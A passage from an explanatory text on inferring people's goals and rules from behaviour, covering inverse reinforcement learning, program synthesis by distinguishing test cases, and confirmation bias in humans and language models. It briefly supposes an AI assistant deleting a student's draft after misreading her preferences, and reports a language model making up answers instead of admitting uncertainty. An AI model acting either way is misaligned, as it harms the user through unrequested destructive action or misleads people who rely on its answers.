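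Asking the player what she wants is sensible, but interpreting her answer still requires an assumption. Her answer, "I wanted to win", is one more action, and a planner that ignores reward could produce it too. Believing her requires the mild but normative assumption that people usually report their goals honestly.

Evidence from inside the agent can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one pair of cards would beat, but Bob is betting as if he had them. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Her action is the same either way, but she would base it on the cards on the table in the first case and on Bob's behavior in the second. Someone who could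 read the program Alice was following could tell which motive she had, provided that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really stood for that.

### Learning errors where the goal is known

If an observer knows a person's goal in some tasks, they can use those tasks to identify the person's errors and correct for the same errors elsewhere. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a tennis player serving, whose reward is plausibly 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, the observer can use the player's choice of serves to infer what the player believes about each serve's chance of success.

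In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this approach on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrators moving through grids. Some planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and half of them also made random mistakes. In one method, a neural network learned how a demonstrator planned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. A second method, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to plan optimally and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

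The researchers scored each inferred reward by how much true reward an optimal planner could earn with it, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that the demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from an optimal planner, then learn both | 86.4% |
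| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% |

The result in the last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without known goals or a presumption of competence, nothing in the method favored the true reward over its opposite. The two successful methods each relied on a normative assumption and on the further assumption that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks.

Using a neural network as the planner lowered the score for perfect demonstrators, from 98.1% with an exact planning algorithm to 86.9% with a network that had learned from known rewards. But the exact algorithm scored only 8.7% for demonstrators who planned well and made random mistakes. Shah and colleagues conclude that observers will need a middle ground between learning people's biases from data and building in what psychologists know about them. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people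 may well have different biases in different tasks.

An agent's errors can help reveal its goals if the observer knows what those errors are. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behavior doesn't show which one it prefers. An overly optimistic agent risks the hole to get the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer that preference.

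An observer can infer less from an agent's actions when it makes weaker assumptions about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning and assumes only that its average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero. In general, an observer can then infer the agent's favorite action in each state but not how it ranks the others. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the agent visits each state.

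### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

A wrong assumption about errors can do harm. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who assumes that people overvalue immediate pleasures might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An AI assistant acting on this conclusion could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

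Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. An observer who assumes that the agent is noisily rational can misjudge how often it makes mistakes and still rank all policies correctly, because this error only rescales the reward. If the observer only needs to find the best policy, the agent just has to take every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the observer assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal, any error in that assumption can make the inferred reward unreliable.

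A slightly wrong discount factor can be much more damaging. The delivery robot has a discount factor of 0.5 and earns 8 points for reaching the customer's building or staying there. Suppose a second robot with the same discount factor gets 1,008 points for arriving, loses 992 for each further step it stays and loses 2,000 for leaving. The two rewards differ only by potential shaping at a discount factor of 0.5, so the robots behave identically. An observer who thinks the factor is 0.51 will therefore infer the same reward for both. But with a factor of 0.51, the best policy is to go to the customer under the first reward and to stay away under the second, so the inferred reward must be badly wrong for at least one robot.

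The second robot's reward is very strange, and larger potentials would produce the same reversal with an even smaller error in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. They prove that no error in the discount factor, or about where actions lead, is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. This result applies to all the standard models of behavior and probably to most new ones. Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the reward, though the proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent to everything.

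These results show that an observer can't trust an inferred reward just because the assumed planner is nearly right. They are worst-case results, though, so they don't imply that inference usually fails. Skalse and Abate recommend evaluating inferred rewards carefully and suggest combining behavior with other kinds of evidence.

### People whose preferences change with time

The standard models also misdescribe how people discount future rewards. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days, some of them take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. An agent that multiplies rewards by γ^t never reverses its preferences like this. *Hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt for some constant k, allows such reversals and fits human behavior better.

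*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterward has a reward of 30. Going home at any point has a reward of 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

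The agent's behavior depends on how it handles this conflict. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee the change, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the change and never buys the membership. All three have the same reward function. An observer who assumed ordinary discounting would have to explain the naive agent's behavior by assuming that it finds buying the membership or going home from the gym rewarding.

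Even knowing exactly how an agent discounts future rewards is not enough to identify its reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, each reward function has another that produces the same behavior in a noisy version of any of these agents. The two reward functions lead to different best policies for an agent with ordinary discounting, unless ordinary discounting and the observed agent's discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away. An assistant designed to help someone plan more consistently could therefore have complete information about the person's habits and still be unable to determine which plan to recommend.

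### Two worlds with the same record

In a proposition from October 2026, Alpay and Alpay (2026, *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*) make a related point about AI systems that advise people based on their diaries and messages. They consider two possible worlds that produce the same record, or the same probabilities for every possible record, but the person prefers action *a* in one and action *b* in the other. Any method that uses only the record then has an error rate of at least one half in one of the two worlds.

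A record of this kind, however long, doesn't distinguish the two worlds, so the method recommends a with the same probability in both, and likewise b. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2. That is the method's success rate in the world where that action is correct.

Alpay and Alpay give the example of someone deciding whether to join a religious community. The diary describes warm dinners with the community's members, but the person has never expressed a preference about commitment, and more descriptions of dinners won't reveal one. Alpay and Alpay argue that the system should report that the question is unresolved rather than advise the person to wait, because waiting is also a choice that the person may not want.

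The proposition assumes that the two worlds are indistinguishable, so it doesn't show how often real records fail to distinguish them. Alpay and Alpay say that a reliable statement from the person, an intervention, or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds could settle the choice. An intervention works only if the person would react differently in the two worlds. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already knows every reaction, and so must trust what the person says or rule out some goals in advance.

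## Finding test cases on which candidate rules disagree

An observer who can question the demonstrator should ask about distinguishing inputs. When the candidates are computer programs, software can search for these inputs and sometimes prove that none remain. Much of this work comes from *program synthesis*, in which a tool generates a program from a description of what the program should do, often just a few examples.

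### Storing and ranking the programs that fit

FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, fills in a spreadsheet column from examples. If a user shows that "323-708-7700" should become "(323) 708-7700", FlashFill looks for a program that joins pieces of text, each either fixed, like the opening parenthesis, or copied from the input. A copied piece has many possible descriptions. For instance, "323" is the first three characters, the first group of digits, and everything before the first hyphen.

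The 14-character output can also be cut into pieces in many ways. Suppose, for simplicity, that ten expressions could produce any given piece. At each of the 13 gaps between characters, a program can either continue the current piece or start a new one with any of ten expressions, which makes 11 options. The first piece also has ten options, so 10 × 11^13 programs, or about 345 trillion, fit this single example.

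A *version space algebra* stores such a set without listing its members. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) describes its three kinds of entry: a list of programs, a union of smaller sets, and a join, which applies an operation such as concatenation to every combination of programs from smaller sets. The phone number has only 14 × 15 / 2 = 105 possible pieces, so 105 lists of ten expressions, plus a record of how the pieces connect, represent all 345 trillion programs. Synthesizers handle sets of up to 10^50 programs this way. When the user adds an example, the tool can search the stored set instead of starting again. If "555.988.0139" should become "(555) 988.0139", copying everything before the first hyphen no longer works, but copying the first three characters or the first group of digits still does.

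FlashFill must fill the column with one program's results, so it ranks the programs that fit, and this ranking is a kind of prior. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna et al., 2020) reports that developers typically build such a ranking with machine learning and then adjust it by hand in response to users' feedback. Even a carefully engineered system may need as many as seven examples to find the intended program.

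Ranking works well when the user can check every row, but mistakes are easy to miss in a large spreadsheet. Le and colleagues quote the Excel author John Walkenbach, who warned that FlashFill "can also lead to lots of bad data". Reading the program didn't make users much more confident, even if they could code. The programs were hard to read, and users weren't sure what they wanted in cases they hadn't seen.

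Many programs can fit the examples even when a tool considers only short programs. In *Programming Not Only by Example*, Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017) studied 14 programming tasks, each with one or two initial examples. For each task, they counted the programs that fitted the examples and were no longer than the correct one. The counts ranged from 2 to 1,663, and six were above 100.

One task was to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string. The initial example was a 29-letter string with the answer "bd", and 674 programs fitted it. The table shows three programs that the synthesizer proposed and the example a user gave to eliminate each one.

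| Proposed program | Example that eliminates it |
|---|---|
| Take the last two letters | cababc → ab |
| Take the second and third letters | bcaaab → aa |
| Skip the first pair and take the alphabetically earliest of the rest | xyzzzy → zz |

To find these examples, the user had to understand each program and what was wrong with it. In a study with 32 developers, those who could respond only with examples took about two to three minutes per round on average. Developers who could instead mark parts of the code to keep or remove took about half as long per round but needed several times as many rounds. Marking code can also remove an unnecessary step, such as reversing a list twice. Examples can't do this, because the programs with and without the step give the same output for every input.

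### Searching for an input that separates two programs

A computer can take over the work of finding the next example. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, combined a *constraint solver*, which finds values that meet a set of logical conditions or proves that there are none, with an *oracle*, a person or program that gives the correct output for any input. The basic loop is:

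1. Find a program that fits all the examples so far.
2. Search for another program that fits them and an input on which the two programs differ.
3. If the search succeeds, ask the oracle for the correct output on that input and add it to the examples. This eliminates at least one of the two programs.
4. If the solver proves that no such program and input exist, stop. All the remaining programs are behaviorally equivalent.

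Jha and colleagues used their method to write short programs that manipulate bits and to work out what deliberately confusing code does. The second use is helpful for analyzing malware, where the confusing code can serve as the oracle because an analyst can run it on any input.

Rounding is a small example of the loop. Suppose a demonstrator rounds 8.1 to 8, 2.4 to 2 and −2.6 to −3. All four rules in the table fit these results, because they differ only on numbers exactly halfway between two whole numbers.

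| What to do with a number ending in .5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round up | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Round away from zero | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Round toward zero | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Round to the nearest even number | 2 | 4 | −2 |

A solver comparing "round up" with "round to the nearest even number" could find the input 2.5, on which they disagree. If the demonstrator answers 3, that eliminates both "round to the nearest even number" and "round toward zero". The solver then compares the two remaining rules, "round up" and "round away from zero", and finds −2.5. The answer −3 leaves only "round away from zero". The two examples now form a teaching set for these four rules, although the observer didn't know the intended rule in advance.

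Random tests could easily have missed the difference, because only one in 1,000 numbers with three decimal places ends in exactly .500.

### Choosing the most useful question

Some distinguishing inputs eliminate more rules than others. Asking about 2.5 leaves two of the four rounding rules whatever the answer is, while asking about 3.5 could leave three. A tool that uses *worst-case elimination* asks about the input whose least helpful answer eliminates the most rules.

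Another approach is to pick the question with the most *expected information*. If p is the probability of each possible answer, the information in bits is

H = Σ p × log2(1/p).

Tiwari and colleagues use the fact that, on average, a question reduces the observer's uncertainty about the intended program by exactly H, the entropy of its answer. The most informative question is therefore the one whose answer the observer finds hardest to predict.

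With eight equally likely candidates, the observer starts with log2(8) = 3 bits of uncertainty. A question that splits them evenly provides 1 bit, so three such questions are enough. If seven candidates give one answer and one gives another, the question provides (7/8) × log2(8/7) + (1/8) × log2(8), or about 0.54 bits. An observer who could ask only questions that isolate one candidate might need seven.

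| Candidates giving each answer | Most candidates that could remain | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 1 bit |
| 7 and 1 | 7 | 0.54 bits |
| 5, 1, 1 and 1 | 5 | 1.55 bits |

In the last row, the two methods select different questions. Worst-case elimination selects the even split, which never leaves more than four candidates. Expected information selects the question with four possible answers because it has a good chance of identifying the intended rule immediately.

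When some candidate rules are more likely than others, a test case that splits them evenly by number may not be the most informative. Suppose one of eight candidates has a probability of 65% and the others have 5% each. A test case that splits them four and four provides only 0.72 bits of information on average, because the group containing the most likely rule has a probability of 80%. A test case that separates that rule from the other seven provides 0.93 bits.

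Both methods choose one question at a time. Finding the sequence of questions that is shortest in the worst case is computationally hard, for the same reason as finding the smallest teaching set. Even scoring a single question exactly can be impractical, since up to 10^20 programs may fit one example. Tiwari and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities from a sample of highly ranked and random programs. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) compared choosing questions by worst-case elimination, by expected information, and at random. Worst-case elimination gave the best balance between the number of questions and computing time. The researchers found this somewhat surprising because the expected-information method also used predicted probabilities.

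### Questions that people can answer

A question that separates the candidates well may still be hard for a person to answer. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo to show what she wants, but in that photo she is also the only person smiling, the only blonde and the person farthest to the left. Earlier tools would choose another photo from her collection and ask her to label it, but the most informative photo might show a crowd, and she could easily make a mistake.

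The researchers' tool, Socrates, describes an imaginary photo instead. In it, Alice is blonde and smiling but not farthest left. Person X is smiling and farthest left but not blonde, and Person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor farthest left. Socrates then prompts the user to choose who should remain unblurred.

| Candidate program | Who remains unblurred | Answer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice | Only Alice |
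| Blur everyone who is not smiling | Alice and X | Alice and X |
| Blur everyone who is not blonde | Alice and Y | Alice and Y |
| Blur everyone who is not farthest left | X | None of the above |

A question in this format has a condition that describes a kind of input and several possible outcomes. Every candidate must produce exactly one of the outcomes when the condition holds, so each answer shows which candidates to keep. The question's *disambiguation power* is

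1 − (candidates in the largest group) / (all candidates).

This is the share of candidates that the least helpful answer eliminates. For the photo question with these four programs, it is 75%, compared with 50% when a question splits eight candidates evenly and 12.5% when it splits them seven to one. Socrates also penalizes complicated questions because people may misread them.

To write a question, Socrates works out when each pair of programs would differ and looks for a short condition that separates as many pairs as possible. It then groups the programs by outcome, merges these groups into at most four of similar size, and finds a short description of each that fits no other group. A language model puts the result into English. Replacing the chosen condition with an arbitrary one that separated two programs roughly doubled the number of questions.

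Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks involving tables, JSON data files, photo editing and image search. It found a program equivalent to the intended one on every task, usually after four to six questions. Three earlier methods solved between 76% and 86% of the tasks they applied to, and the two tested on JSON tasks failed on more than a third of them.

Most of these failures came from stopping too early. The earlier methods draw their questions from a fixed collection of inputs and stop when all the remaining programs agree on that collection. They then return one of those programs at random, even though the programs may differ on other inputs. The collections in these experiments contained an average of 75 tables or a few hundred files or images.

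The perfect score was largely to be expected, because the intended program was always among the candidates and an automated oracle answered every question correctly. A theorem in the paper guarantees success under those conditions, apart from approximations in the software. For example, Socrates checks programs with loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so the researchers also checked the final programs by hand.

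In one study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% in the older format, which asked for the output for a particular input. If errors were independent, someone answering four questions would get them all right 61% of the time with multiple choice and 17% of the time with the older format. A single wrong answer eliminates the intended program, so even with multiple choice, ordinary users would fail much more often than the automated oracle did.

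### Specifications from tests and traces

A specification can also state conditions that a program must meet, without giving a program that meets them. In *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, Liu, Müller and colleagues (2026) tried to infer such conditions for software whose owners don't want to show the code to an outside AI system. They gave GPT-5.4 test code and *traces*, which are records of a program's state before and after it runs. The model then wrote a formal contract for the program.

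One example program deposits money into an account. The tests checked only the balance, but the traces also recorded a checksum, a number used to detect errors.

| Deposit | Balance | Checksum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 → 15 | 7 → 162 |
| 3 | 20 → 23 | 7 → 100 |
| 7 | 0 → 7 | 7 → 224 |

The model inferred that a deposit adds the amount deposited to the balance and 31 times that amount to the checksum. This was correct, but the checksum started at 7 in all three traces, so the rule "the new checksum is 7 plus 31 times the deposit" fits them equally well. A second deposit into the same account would distinguish the two rules, because the checksum would no longer start at 7.

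To catch this kind of mistake, the researchers' method runs a checker on the owner's own computers that searches for a case in which the real code violates the contract. A separate check tests whether the contract allows every recorded behavior. If either check fails, the model gets feedback and tries again, for up to three rounds.

Contracts for 11 of the 22 programs passed both checks, seven of them on the first attempt. In nine of the other 11 cases, the model used valid notation that the checker didn't support, and in two, the checker gave no useful counterexample. This preliminary result therefore reflects the checker's limits more than the model's ability to infer a specification.

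A contract that passes may still leave out something important. If the deposit contract specified only the balance, it would pass both checks but allow any checksum. The method also treats the existing code as correct, so it would turn a bug into a requirement.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a test for missing requirements that changes the outputs in correct examples and measures how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects. Experts had given a strong rating to one specification for finding the elements shared by two lists. The test showed that this specification accepted an empty list even when the lists shared elements, because it required every element of the output to be shared but didn't require the output to include every shared element.

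### Combining demonstrations with language

When an observer can only watch an agent act, a detour can reveal a missing rule. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to avoid lava and reach a charging tile. The robot slips into water and then detours to a drying tile, which would be surprising if it only had to avoid lava and recharge. The method searches for labels that would make the behavior less surprising, such as marking "water, then charger" as a failure. It then finds a small *automaton*, a simple machine with a finite number of states, that fits those labels.

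*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi et al., 2024) adds a language model that is given a description of the task. The more successful version of the method repeatedly finds two of the smallest automata that fit the labels so far, picks a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks the model which automaton is right. If the description leaves out the drying rule, the model has no basis for judging "water, then charger". Letting the model answer "unsure" improved the results, because otherwise it often made up an answer.

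Without questions to the language model, the method never found an automaton that scored as well as the true one before the researchers stopped the search. When it could ask questions, many runs found the true automaton, and others found rules that were almost impossible to tell apart from it using those demonstrations in that grid. Even when the description included every rule, the method still needed the demonstrations. These experiments used one task and Mixtral-8x7B, an older model, so they don't show how well current models would do.

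Demonstrations can also suggest rules that nobody intended. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) infer rules from how people arrange objects, keeping a pattern only if random arrangements would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose someone packs five boxes and, in each one, every can is to the right of every orange. If half of all random arrangements had this pattern, it would appear in all five boxes by chance only 3% of the time, which is below the method's 5% cutoff. With four boxes, the figure would be 6%, and the method would reject the pattern. But an observer who considers hundreds of patterns will probably find a few that pass by luck, so it is still worth asking the person who packed the boxes which patterns they intended.

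### A procedure for rules in ordinary language

The same approach can help when a request is in ordinary language. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A system called TiCoder has a language model write several programs for a request, finds tests on which they differ, and asks the user whether each proposed result is right. The user can answer "Yes", "No" or "Undef". In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgments about AI-written code from 40% to 84%.

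Rules such as "delete advertisements" are harder to test because a computer can't run them directly. An observer can use people or language models as executors instead. Suppose the moderator of a neighborhood forum has deleted "Selling my old bike, $50" and "Guitar lessons, $30 an hour" but kept "Lost cat on Elm Street". The observer wants to write down the moderator's rule and could proceed as follows:

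1. Generate varied candidates. Ask several people or models for rules that fit the record, and show them the existing candidates so that they look for something different. Candidates here might include "delete offers to sell something", "delete posts that mention money" and "delete advertisements".
2. Have several executors apply each candidate to the original posts without seeing the moderator's decisions. Discard or rewrite any candidate that doesn't reproduce those decisions.
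3. Search for disagreements. Change one feature of an old post at a time, or ask a model for a post that two rules would treat differently. Then have the executors apply every rule to the new posts, since the model may be wrong about where the rules differ.
4. Ask the moderator about the post that best divides the candidates. Describe the post plainly, without revealing which rule predicts which answer, and allow "it depends" and "I haven't decided".
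5. Discard the rules that fail, add the answer to the specification as a worked case, and generate new candidates that fit the longer record. Repeat until new candidates and a new search turn up no disagreement that matters.

Suppose three executors apply the candidates to three new posts. The table shows how many of them would delete each one.

| New post | Delete offers to sell something | Delete posts that mention money | Delete advertisements |
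|---|---|---|---|
| $100 reward for my lost cat | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Yard sale on Saturday | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Free sofa, collect today | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first two posts separate the rule about money from the others. On the free sofa post, the executors disagree about what counts as an advertisement, and more agreement about the other posts wouldn't resolve this. If the moderator would keep the sofa post, the observer can either prefer the rule about selling or add "free items are not advertisements" to the rule about advertisements. With only one executor, the observer would have missed the ambiguity or mistaken it for a clear difference between the rules.

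The evidence for this procedure is indirect. Researchers have tested parts of it, mostly on programs, where the computer applies each candidate rule exactly. When the rules are written in ordinary language, an executor's mistake can look like a difference between two rules, so it is worth repeating a surprising result with another executor before asking the moderator about it.

### Where the search fails

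The search may end with a single rule even if the intended rule was never a candidate. Suppose the person rounding numbers rounds anything above 1,000 to the nearest ten. The answers for 2.5 and −2.5 would still leave "round away from zero", and the solver would correctly find no other candidate that disagrees with it. An answer of "none of the above" can reveal that a rule is missing, but only if a question covers a case where the missing rule gives a different answer from the candidates. The observer should therefore also test the final rule on cases chosen independently of the candidates, including unusually large numbers.

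One wrong answer can eliminate the intended rule, so reducing a contradicted rule's weight is safer than discarding it. If two rules predict different answers to a yes-or-no question, and people answer such questions correctly 88.5% of the time, one answer should change the odds between the rules by a factor of 0.885/0.115, or about 8. Later answers can then restore the intended rule. Reweighting takes more questions than discarding, and it won't help if the person misunderstands every question in the same way.

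Proving that no disagreement remains is often impossible, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output. Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by considering only programs without loops. Other methods use random tests instead, which can show only that disagreements are probably rare among cases from the same source. For rules in ordinary language, failing to find a disagreement may just mean that nobody thought of the right case.

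Sometimes the demonstrator has no settled intention. The forum moderator may never have thought about free sofas, and if the observer insists on a yes or no, the answer may depend on the wording of the question. If the moderator doesn't care about such posts, either rule will do. If the moderator cares but hasn't decided, the specification should list free items as an open case and include an instruction for the executor to ask when one comes up.

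## How people and language models test a rule they have guessed

Software can compute which question would eliminate the most rules, but people and language models usually choose their own tests, often with one favorite rule in mind. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down three numbers at a time, with their reason for choosing them, and he told them whether the numbers fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If it was wrong, he told them so and they continued, for up to 45 minutes.

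The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six of the 29 students got it right on their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, most often that the numbers rise by two, and one never announced a rule. By the end, 21 students had found the correct rule.

The six tested eight triples on average before announcing a rule, while the 22 tested fewer than four. The ratio of triples that contradicted a student's stated ideas to triples that fit them averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. The table shows the complete record of a 19-year-old who needed five announcements.

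| Triples she tested | Answer | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; 1, 3, 5 | yes to all | Start with any number and add two each time |
| 2, 6, 10; 1, 50, 99 | yes to both | The middle number is the average of the other two |
| 3, 10, 17; 0, 3, 6 | yes to both | Neighboring numbers differ by the same amount |
| 12, 8, 4 | no | Add the same number each time |
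| 1, 4, 9 | yes | Any three numbers in order of size |

One participant's second, third and fourth guesses are almost the same rule in different words. Wason compares this to magic, where a believer can blame a failed spell on its wording. The last triple, 1, 4, 9, was the first she tried that wasn't evenly spaced, and it led her directly to the answer.

### Why more confirming cases could not help

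Suppose a student guesses "even numbers rising by two". Every triple that fits this guess is in increasing order, so Wason's rule accepts it. The student could test any number of these triples without finding out that the guess is wrong.

To refute the guess, the student needs a triple that the guess rejects and the true rule accepts. The triple 2, 4, 7 works, but 6, 4, 2 doesn't, because both rules reject it. If the numbers run from 1 to 100, there are a million possible triples, of which 161,700 are in increasing order and only 48 fit the guess. A random triple therefore refutes the guess about 16% of the time, and there is a 17% chance that none of ten random triples will refute it. Wason recommends a quicker method, which is to change an accepted triple just enough to break the guess. For example, the student can change the 6 in 2, 4, 6 to a 7 without having another rule in mind.

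The students may have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6, because ordinary number puzzles have one right answer. But this can't explain why nine students announced at least two wrong rules, since their first mistake had shown them that other rules were possible. Immediately after Wason rejected a rule, the next triple a student tried still fit that rule more than half the time.

### Guesses that are too narrow or too broad

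Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that testing cases where the guess predicts a yes is a sensible habit that the 2-4-6 task makes look foolish. They call these tests *positive*, and tests where the guess predicts a no *negative*. Which kind can refute a guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. The table shows this for the guess "rising by two".

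| True rule | The guess is | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising numbers | too narrow | none | 2, 4, 7 (yes) |
| Consecutive even numbers, rising | too broad | 1, 3, 5 (no) | none |
| Three even numbers | overlapping | 1, 3, 5 (no) | 4, 6, 2 (yes) |
| Falling numbers | completely separate | 6, 8, 10 (no) | 6, 4, 2 (yes) |
| Rising by two | correct | none | none |

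The fourth row can't occur in Wason's task, because 2, 4, 6 fits both the guess and the true rule. In the last row, nothing can refute the guess, so a student who is right gets the same results as one who hasn't yet found the exception.

Positive tests are often the better choice when the rule picks out something rare. Suppose an auditor examines 10 of every 1,000 expense claims. An observer's guessed rule also picks out 10, but only six are right, so it wrongly includes four claims and misses four others. Checking a claim that the guessed rule picks out reveals an error 40% of the time, while checking one of the other 990 does so only 0.4% of the time. In general, if the guess and the truth each cover a share p of all cases, a random positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute the guess as a random negative one. The 2-4-6 task is different because the guess, "rising by two", is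 far too narrow, covering just 96 of the triples between 1 and 100.

Instead of searching through 990 claims for the four missed ones, the observer can do better by starting with claims the auditor examined and checking whether the rule picks them out. This check reveals a miss four times in ten. Klayman and Ha note that meteorologists do both kinds of check. They look for tornadoes where their theory predicts them, and they study the conditions where people have sighted tornadoes.

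The choice also depends on which error would do more harm. A manager who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should follow up on the applicants a rule selects. A doctor trying to contain a dangerous infection should recheck the people a rule classifies as uninfected.

### Tests that could have removed a rival

A test that feels confirming can still be useful. Both 8, 10, 12 and 1, 3, 5 fit the guess "rising by two", and Wason would have said yes to both. The yes to 1, 3, 5 eliminates "consecutive even numbers" and "three even numbers". The yes to 8, 10, 12 eliminates none of the rules in the table that accept 2, 4, 6, because they all accept 8, 10, 12 too. Testing 6, 4, 2 feels more like trying to prove oneself wrong, but the no eliminates only "three even numbers", so the guess and the true rule both remain possible.

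It therefore helps to write down what each rival rule predicts before running a test, and to choose another test if they all predict the same result. An observer who can't think of any rivals can still test two kinds of case. The first fits the guess but otherwise differs as much as possible from earlier cases, such as −7, −5, −3 after several triples of positive even numbers. If it is rejected, the guess is too broad. The second changes an accepted case just enough to break the guess, such as 2, 4, 7. If it is accepted, the guess is too narrow. The approvals and near misses that identified the clerk's rule worked in much the same way.

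### Confirmation bias in language models

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave 11 language models a version of Wason's task. Each of the 80 games began with a triple that fit four rules, such as "all prime numbers", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "never increasing", and one of the four was the hidden rule. On each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess and then tested a triple, but it was never told whether its guesses were right. Another model turned each guess into a short program that checked whether the tested triple fit it. The researchers measured confirmation bias by dividing the number of tested triples that did not fit the guess by the number that did, so a lower ratio means more bias.

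With ordinary instructions, every model mostly tested triples that fit its guess. The ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and the models found between 6% and 73% of the hidden rules. Higher ratios generally went with more success, with clear exceptions. When three Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering, they found more rules even though their ratios fell by more than half.

The ratio also counts every positive test as a sign of bias. Jhaveri and colleagues justify this by saying that their hidden rules are generally broad, but a few are narrow, such as "all cube numbers". A model that guesses "at least one odd number" when the rule is "all cube numbers" may need a positive test to discover its mistake.

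Two prompts based on research with people reduced the bias. One told the model to pick a feature of the last triple and test a triple with the opposite feature. The other used the label DAX for triples that fit the hidden rule and MED for all others, and asked the model to find a rule for each. In an earlier experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, people did much better at the 2-4-6 task with these labels, although they used even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and looked for examples of both.

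Among the six models that reasoned at length, the two prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. The other five improved slightly with the first prompt and got slightly worse with the second. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had chosen under the "opposites" prompt, it found more rules without the prompt. It also got better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 math competition, up from 33% before the training. A larger model's improvement was too small to rule out chance.

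Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, designed games in which the first guess would usually be too narrow. In one, the model received the names of a bat, a seabird and a tarsier (a small primate). All three are vertebrates, but the hidden rule was "animal". On each of its 20 turns, the model could either test three new items or guess the rule. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of the 100 games, GPT-OSS-120B 68%, GLM-5 58%, DeepSeek-V3.1 41%, Qwen3.5-9B 21% and GPT-5-Nano 12%.

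Models that relied on positive tests won less often. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for models without extended reasoning. In a regression on all 1,200 games, a typical model's predicted win rate falls from about 75% when a fifth of its tests are positive to about 20% when four fifths are. This is only a correlation, and a model that understands the game better may both choose better tests and make better guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the choice of tests matters, because their prompts changed how the same models tested.

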